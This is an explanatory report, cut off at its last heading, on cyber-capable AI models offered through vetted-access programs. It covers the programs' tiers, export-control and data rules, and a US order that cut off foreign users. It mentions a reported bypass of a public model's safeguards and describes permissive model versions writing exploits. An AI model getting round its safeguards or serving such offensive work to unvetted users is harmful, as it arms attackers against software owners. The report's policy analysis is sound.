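# Trusted AI access programs across borders: export controls, sanctions, data rules and who gets to defend

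## What trusted access programs are and which laws they meet

A trusted access program gives vetted users an AI model, or abilities of a model, that its developer withholds from the public. The best-known programs are for cybersecurity and come from two American companies. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organizations use the model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for security flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, which are based in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power and water.

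A program with foreign members, or with members who employ foreigners, is subject to older laws on exports, sanctions and personal data, and to newer rules that give governments a say in who may use the strongest models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

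### Why the same model serves attackers and defenders

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't mean to allow, such as crash a machine or read its files. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the change that removes it. A defender looks for vulnerabilities, often builds an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real, and then writes a patch. An attacker also looks for vulnerabilities and builds an exploit, but then uses it. People in the field call these skills dual-use because the work is the same up to the last step.

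OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type it before a release, and a thief might type the same words about code copied from somebody else. Because the requests are identical, a model trained to refuse the thief will refuse the programmer too.

A developer can still vary what a model will do according to who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three versions of one model responded to a request for a working exploit of an already published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks whether a site runs an affected version. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it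 on, but would not aim the exploit at a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group of professional testers, prepared the live attack and broke into a test service.

OpenAI added that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. In May, then, the top level of access mainly gave users fewer refusals rather than a more capable model. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most hacking tasks even where Astra does not refuse, as reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber goes first to a limited number of customers, so defenders outside the program now lack a more capable model as well as a more permissive one.

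Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level hacking ability to the public. (A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with dual-use security work blocked.) Keeping the model in-house would not have helped any defenders. Anthropic argued for giving access to selected users because it expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted the owners of important software to fix what they could before then.

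A head start helps only as much as defenders use it to fix flaws. By June, Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, because the model found them faster than people could deal with them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, doubt the motive, and count warnings about dangerous models among the announcements that developers make while raising enormous sums. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI objected to limiting access to a short list of users. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised access for thousands of verified individuals. It still kept its most permissive model for a limited group of vetted firms and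 researchers, so the two companies' practices are more alike than their tone suggests.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

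*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own testers, lists the model's skill at turning flaws into exploits and combining those exploits into complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model separately. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so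 the result applies to small, weakly protected systems, and it is unclear whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In a second simulation, which included industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers.

The fullest outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Epoch also reports in an appendix that the version Glasswing members received did complete the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

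The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations ran 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

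This evidence suggests that a foreign defender without access loses less than the launch announcement implies. The defender can still find many flaws with public models but needs more skilled people to check them. An attacker, whose goal is the exploit itself, would gain more from the same model, which is a fair argument for restricting it.

### Holding the weights and using the model remotely

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, alter it, and train away its refusals. With remote access, the user sends text over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send text back, while the weights stay on those computers. Glasswing members use the model this way, through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

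A provider of remote access can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide in June because customers had only used them remotely. Nobody can monitor or withdraw a model this way once its weights are published. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI scheduled for full release in July 2026. It finished the same 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

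Export law predates the distinction between sending a model's weights abroad and letting people abroad use the model remotely, and does not handle it well. US regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) define an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Sending a file of weights to Munich resembles the transmissions the rule describes. An engineer in Munich who types a question to a model running in Virginia receives an answer but no weights. Lawyers disagree about whether the answer, or the use itself, counts as an export.

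A customer can also use a model's output without being able to instruct the model. Anthropic's scanning service, Claude Security, works this way, running Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returning findings. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a suggested patch.

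### Four kinds of rule

Export controls limit which goods, software and technology may leave a country or reach foreigners inside it. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. Boston College's *Key Definitions* defines the destination as the country of the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

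Sanctions forbid dealings with listed people, organizations and places. For instance, an American developer may not sell to a company that is at least half owned by a bank on the US Treasury's blocking list, even if the company itself is not on the list.

Government selection or review gives officials a say in who may use a model, or in what order. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which the government sees certain powerful models before any trusted partner does, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered.

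Data residency is a commitment or requirement to store data in a given territory. Data localization laws require data to stay in a country or restrict its transfer abroad. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows transfers of personal data outside the bloc only under set conditions.

### One company, four questions

Suppose a German power company wants to use an American model to scan the software that opens and closes switches on its grid. It applies to Anthropic's current program for security professionals, which has three levels of access.

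Export control comes first, because access can't go ahead unless the export is lawful. The question is whether letting the company's staff use the model releases anything controlled to foreign persons and, if so, whether Anthropic has a license. In ordinary times the answer may quickly be no, but under the June order every German employee counted as a foreign national, including one working at an American subsidiary. Sanctions law raises two more questions, which are whether anyone on a sanctions list owns a large enough share of the company for restrictions to apply, and whether any user will log in from a prohibited place.

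The company may need approval from American officials, depending on what it wants to do. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, most operators of critical infrastructure need only the lowest level of access, which has a target of a decision within two days. If the company's testers want to stage high-risk attacks on grid systems, they need the highest level. Anthropic reviews each application for that level with the US government, sets no deadline and caps the team at 25 users.

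The scan would send source code to the provider, perhaps with descriptions of the network's structure, and would produce a list of unfixed vulnerabilities. This raises questions about where the provider will store the material, for how long, and who may read it. Anthropic requires data retention from program members by default because its staff need records to detect misuse, but the customer's security officers may have instructions to keep such material in Germany. An arrangement to store nothing, known as zero data retention, would reassure them, but the developer could not then review what a supposed defender had been doing.

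Complying with one rule can make it harder to comply with another. Anthropic verifies applicants partly through government-issued photo identification, which helps confirm who is using its model but also sends employees' personal data to an American company. The rules can also change after admission. The power company can choose its users and negotiate over storage, but it has no say if the US government changes the license terms once the company depends on the scans.

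### Defensive parity

Defensive parity means that defenders in different countries can find and fix flaws with tools about as good as each other's and their attackers'. If Washington cut off every private user, American and German utilities would be equally badly off, but they would still lack parity with an attacker that had a strong model of its own. A German company could have parity even with a different model, such as a European or open-weight one, if it found and repaired the same flaws just as quickly.

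Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the country that produces them can revoke access in days, regardless of alliances. They see this dependence as mainly a future danger, because unpatched systems and default passwords still account for most successful break-ins, but one that grows as the models improve.

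## How a foreign organization is admitted to a program

At first, Anthropic picked a short list of organizations whose software many people depend on, while OpenAI invited applications and checked identities. By October 2026 both companies ran application programs with several levels of access, but they still offer foreign applicants different things.

### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's members

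Project Glasswing had 12 launch partners among its roughly 50 early members. Quartz names seven of the partners, all large American companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan.

Organizations outside the first group had to persuade Anthropic to admit them. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Companies that work with industrial control systems, the computers that open valves and switch power lines, felt overlooked. A person familiar with the discussions said that those who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms", as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, was among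 the organizations that met White House cyber officials to discuss Mythos, an opportunity that a water company in a small country did not have.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including more companies from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It explained its choice by saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most members. This test favors companies that write software for others. A waterworks serving 40,000 people would not pass it, however badly it needed help, but it would benefit if the maker of its control software were a member and fixed the product.

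A foreign organization outside the program would benefit sooner if members could warn it about what they found. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Quartz reports that he urged Anthropic's competitors to take the same approach.

Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The June announcement doesn't list them, but Anthropic has since published the requirements for its Specialized Access level, which Glasswing members are joining. Under Anthropic's current rules, an organization at that level must attest that it has:

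- a second login step that a fake website can't capture;
- API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, that it replaces at least every seven days;
- company accounts, a single company login, and devices that it manages and protects against malware;
- controls on outgoing network traffic;
- background checks on staff.

Most large companies can meet the technical items. Background checks may be harder in countries where employment law limits what an employer can ask.

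Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic took the figure from a survey of a limited number of partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times larger. The figure does not measure how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

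### Applying to Anthropic

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then relaxed the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. (A red team is a group that attacks its own side's systems, with permission, to find the weak points.)

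An organization applies through an online portal. An administrator of its account gives the organization's legal name, address and business registration number, describes its security work, and proves their own identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Individuals can also apply, but only for Defense Access.

The applicant then attests to its security controls. Under Defense Access, applicants have needed only a second login step and weekly replacement of API keys. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys.

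For Red Team Access, the applicant must also show that attacking systems is its job. A testing firm needs one recognized credential in its own name. Most of the credentials on Anthropic's list are open to foreign firms: membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, a recent credit in the CVE catalog of known vulnerabilities, or accreditation from a body such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these can offer a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted test report or similar proof of recent work. A company's own red team needs evidence of the company's security program, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, and someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance.

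Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed those reviews. An applicant who requests a higher level but qualifies for a lower one can use the lower one in the meantime. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic says it considers the legal and regulatory environment an organization works in, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities, and "the risk that access could be compelled". An honest and competent company could therefore be rejected because of its government's powers over it, however good its evidence. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The criteria don't list countries, so an applicant can't tell beforehand whether its location counts against it. The US government also takes part in reviews at the Specialized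 level.

After approval, an administrator in most organizations has to turn on the access and assign it to a workspace, a separate part of the account with its own list of users. Anthropic advises giving each access level its own workspace and limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users.

### OpenAI's program, from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with a limited set of partner organizations and automated identity checks to reduce refusals of security work. In April it added levels to the program and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* describes a plan, published on 30 April, to include governments "at every level" as well as hospitals, school districts and water utilities. OpenAI didn't name the governments, but the plan's introduction refers to the "US and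 its allies". A source told Axios for *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI had also begun briefing America's closest intelligence allies about joining.

By June, Trusted Access for Cyber had become the access rules for Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. It had three levels, one for each version of GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, *Trusted Access for Cyber*). In August, OpenAI replaced them with two, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

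OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login, and found a wide gap between Blue and Red access. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. Blue removed the outer filters that screen requests, but the model itself still refused. Teams that review code and study malware don't usually need to make such requests, so the refusals affect them less. A foreign team that wants to prove a flaw is dangerous by exploiting it needs Red.

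To apply, an organization describes its security team, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. On the application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI also asks whether the applicant is a government entity or acts for one. Individuals must be at least 18, and since 1 September they must log in with a physical security key. OpenAI decides each case on identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion gives reviewers a lot of discretion. A paid contract doesn't guarantee admission.

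OpenAI's help page for Daybreak has no clause on country, export law or sanctions. Users must do only lawful, authorized work and follow OpenAI's terms and usage policies. A foreign applicant therefore can't tell from the program's published rules whether its location matters.

### What each level unlocks now

Vetted organizations and individuals can use Claude Mythos 5.2 at all three of Anthropic's access levels. It is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, but its safeguards allow different amounts of security work at each level. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent by the user and $40 per million written by the model. In April, Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model only to organizations it had chosen. Six months later, it began taking applications for Mythos models from freelance researchers with an ordinary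 paid account.

OpenAI restricts its newest model more tightly. It first gave the full hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies in the trusted access program, which it would not name to Fortune (2026). Blue members get the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only with the same safeguards as everyone else. To get fewer refusals from that model, a member needs Red approval and must switch it on for each request.

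| Level | Who can apply | Main work | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2, with the tightest safeguards of the three levels |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks, exploit development | Mythos 5.2, with fewer restrictions |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | High-risk tests of critical systems | Mythos 5.2, with the fewest restrictions |
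| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | GPT-6.2 Astra with ordinary safeguards; GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

Red approval doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI approves organizations for that model separately, verifies their security setup, and accepts direct requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

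### Limits on use, monitoring and the end of access

Both companies limit members to internal use unless the company gives further permission. Without this limit, one approved firm could supply the model to any number of people nobody had vetted. A member may test its own systems, and OpenAI also allows tests of other systems with their owner's explicit authorization. OpenAI sends security vendors to a separate partner program, while Anthropic considers each service separately. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which a member's staff run the model and customers get only the finished report, and for defensive products whose users can't instruct the model or see its raw output. It isn't yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts.

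Monitoring continues after admission. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and its staff review activity that automated checks have flagged. OpenAI also monitors accounts, and admission to Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention. Both companies keep some safeguards in place after approval. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every access level.

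Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it can remove a member who serves customers without approval. A member who adds too many users to a Red Team or Specialized workspace loses access in every workspace until the number comes back down.

Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff couldn't override or explain the result. The June order also cut off users who had broken no rule, on a much larger scale.

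### A chosen list against open application

A developer that admits only 50 organizations can get to know them and watch their accounts closely. If those organizations maintain widely used software, each repair also protects people outside the program. A short list therefore made sense for the first weeks, when nobody could yet release the model safely.

This works poorly for organizations not on the list, however. They had no published standard to meet, so their chances depended on whether Anthropic thought of them or they could get its attention, and both favor large companies with people in San Francisco or Washington. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools, and the list could not grow that large.

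Open application can reach those numbers, and the requirements are mostly public. Its weakness is that a passport shows who someone is but not what they intend to do. OpenAI concedes on its application form that the extra information it collects won't prevent all misuse, and it relies on its other safeguards as well. Automated checks can also go wrong for many people at once, as the August error showed.

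The two designs have since become much more similar. Each company now has an entry level open to individuals and a top level that few organizations can reach. Google, the other large American developer, is a partner in Anthropic's Glasswing and also sells approved customers access to Claude through its cloud.

### A small utility and a lone maintainer

A Portuguese water company with two IT staff, for example, would not have been chosen for Glasswing. It can now apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and a company of that size can meet the published requirements. After admission, however, its two staff would have little time alongside their other IT work to check and fix the problems a model finds.

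American utilities get more help with that part. Through Daybreak for America, OpenAI offers its models to local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks, and is running a pilot to train state and local defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic opened a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program in October that gives defenders of power, water and transport systems models, threat research and on-site engineers, though the engineers can't visit every small waterworks.

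The Portuguese company will more likely use these models through a product it buys. Anthropic is working with security firms to build Mythos into the tools that hospitals and utilities already use, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. The customer receives a list of suggested patches without applying to a program. If the company hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply and then get separate approval to work for clients.

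An open-source maintainer, who looks after free software that others build on, is better placed. Projects that sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner get regular free scans by the company's strongest models, so a maintainer in Nairobi or Kraków can get findings without handling Mythos directly. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in usage credits for organizations that help maintainers. OpenAI runs a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source code, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists among Daybreak's original parts.

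A maintainer who wants to use the model directly can apply as an individual. Anthropic gives approved individuals Mythos 5.2 at the Defense level, which requires buying usage credits on the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI gives them Daybreak Blue, where GPT-6 Sol refuses less often but GPT-6.2 Astra behaves as it does for the public. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher levels, so a maintainer who needs a full exploit to convince a doubtful vendor must find an approved organization to write it.

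## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

The order of 12 June 2026 gave a vetted defender in Munich no more right to use Anthropic's newest models than an anonymous subscriber in Manila. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

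### Suspicion before the launch

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic's foreign partners before Fable came out. Some weeks earlier, the company had given the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI*, Fortune's reconstruction of the episode (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), cites The Washington Post for this account. The Post also reported that the administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

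According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened export controls at this point, a couple of weeks before it used them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the telecom firm without needing the threat. The National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying and helps protect government networks, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

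Anthropic and the administration had also fought over a Pentagon contract earlier in the year. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labeling the company a supply chain risk. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

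### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

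The two sides describe Friday's events differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't describe the threat. Both accounts could be true, since the official described a request and the Anthropic source described an ultimatum.

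The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to provide either family of models to anyone in another country, or to a foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign persons inside the United States. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he warned that violating them could bring civil and criminal penalties.

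The order was formally a licensing requirement, not a ban, but Anthropic would have needed a license before anyone abroad could use a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Because it couldn't sort its users by nationality, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m. It left its other models running.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the order a misunderstanding. It also repeated the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay the same month.

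### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, sometimes after inviting public comment. An is-informed letter applies only to the company that receives it. The regulations allow BIS to notify a company "individually by specific notice" that certain exports need a license, and the requirement binds the company once it has been told, or "is informed". The section that Lutnick used covers cases with an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

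The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) writes that BIS treats a breach of such a letter like a breach of any other license requirement. The letters are private and normally come from a deputy assistant secretary or that official's designee, according to another firm, Miller & Chevalier. Lutnick, a cabinet member, signed this one himself. The public learned of it from Anthropic and press reports, and a US official confirmed only that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

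The procedure is fast partly because BIS can send an is-informed letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

BIS can also use these letters for products that no published rule controls. It sent them to chip companies in 2022 before issuing its broad October rule on chip exports to China. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the letters treated companies unequally, since one firm might need a license to sell something a competitor could ship freely.

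In April 2025 BIS used a letter to restrict Nvidia's H20 chips, and in May it sent letters telling three makers of chip-design software to stop selling to Chinese companies without a license. Kirkland & Ellis called the May letters a novel use of the tool because they covered a whole country, while earlier letters had traditionally named particular customers. BIS withdrew the May letters on 2 July with immediate effect, and the companies began restoring their customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The customers lost and regained the software in under six weeks, and BIS published no rule when it imposed the restriction or when it lifted it.

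Lutnick's letter to Anthropic went much further. It applied to every country, including close allies, and to people who would only use the model remotely. Lawyers dispute whether the law he cited allows either. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. He urged Congress to legislate standards and a defined process if the government means to switch frontier models on and off.

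### Who lost access and who kept it

The order hurt American customers as well as foreign ones. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026), and asked the court to vacate the order. It argues, among other things, that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute.

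Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A long ban would also make it hard for American AI companies to hire abroad.

Anthropic had given the older Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organizations, including the US government, and some Glasswing members kept it after the order, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Lutnick's main sentence referred to "the Mythos or Fable models" without version numbers, but Anthropic's public statement treated the order as covering only the two new models. Those members could keep searching for flaws with the model that Glasswing had started with. They lost an upgrade that few of them had received, and those few had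 received it only three days before the order.

A foreign company outside Glasswing lost more, in a sense, because Fable was the only Mythos-class model it could buy. But Fable's safeguards blocked most of the security work that makes such a model valuable to defenders, so in the short run the company mainly lost a very good general model. The order did more lasting harm to the company's confidence that it could rely on any American model in its plans.

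### Security experts ask for the models back

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. The signers included Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and Joe Levy, chief executive of Sophos. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted just over 40 signatures that evening. Two days later, AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gives more than 120. The counts probably differ because people kept signing.

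They argued that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers, since only defenders obey such rules. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they called these models "quite good" at security work but "not uniquely good", and wrote that people could do the same work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi. According to Defense One (2026), they also asked for public rule-making with advice from industry and academia, and for open enforcement that gives a company time to fix a problem.

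The signers' claim that these models are not unique fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's own defense was narrower than the signers', saying that the reported bypass had not unlocked those abilities. If the signers were right about the whole class of models, there would be little reason to restrict Mythos either, and the case for Glasswing would be weaker.

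Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence supported the order, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had sent similar letters to other developers, and who could decide to restore access. A foreign customer would have needed those answers to guess how long the ban would last. The members asked for a reply by 26 June.

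### The exemption of 26 June

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by the weekend and met officials, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no company can currently build. By Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a joint method for judging when a bypass is dangerous.

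The Commerce Department first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter reported by Semafor. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government and that adequate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

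Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did not change access for a German utility. Access now depended more on an engineer's employer than on citizenship. An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, while an American engineer at an unapproved one could not, because Anthropic still had no way to serve the general public.

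The law firm Mayer Brown suggested in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government. No such rule existed when the order came or when it ended four days later.

### Fable's return and its conditions

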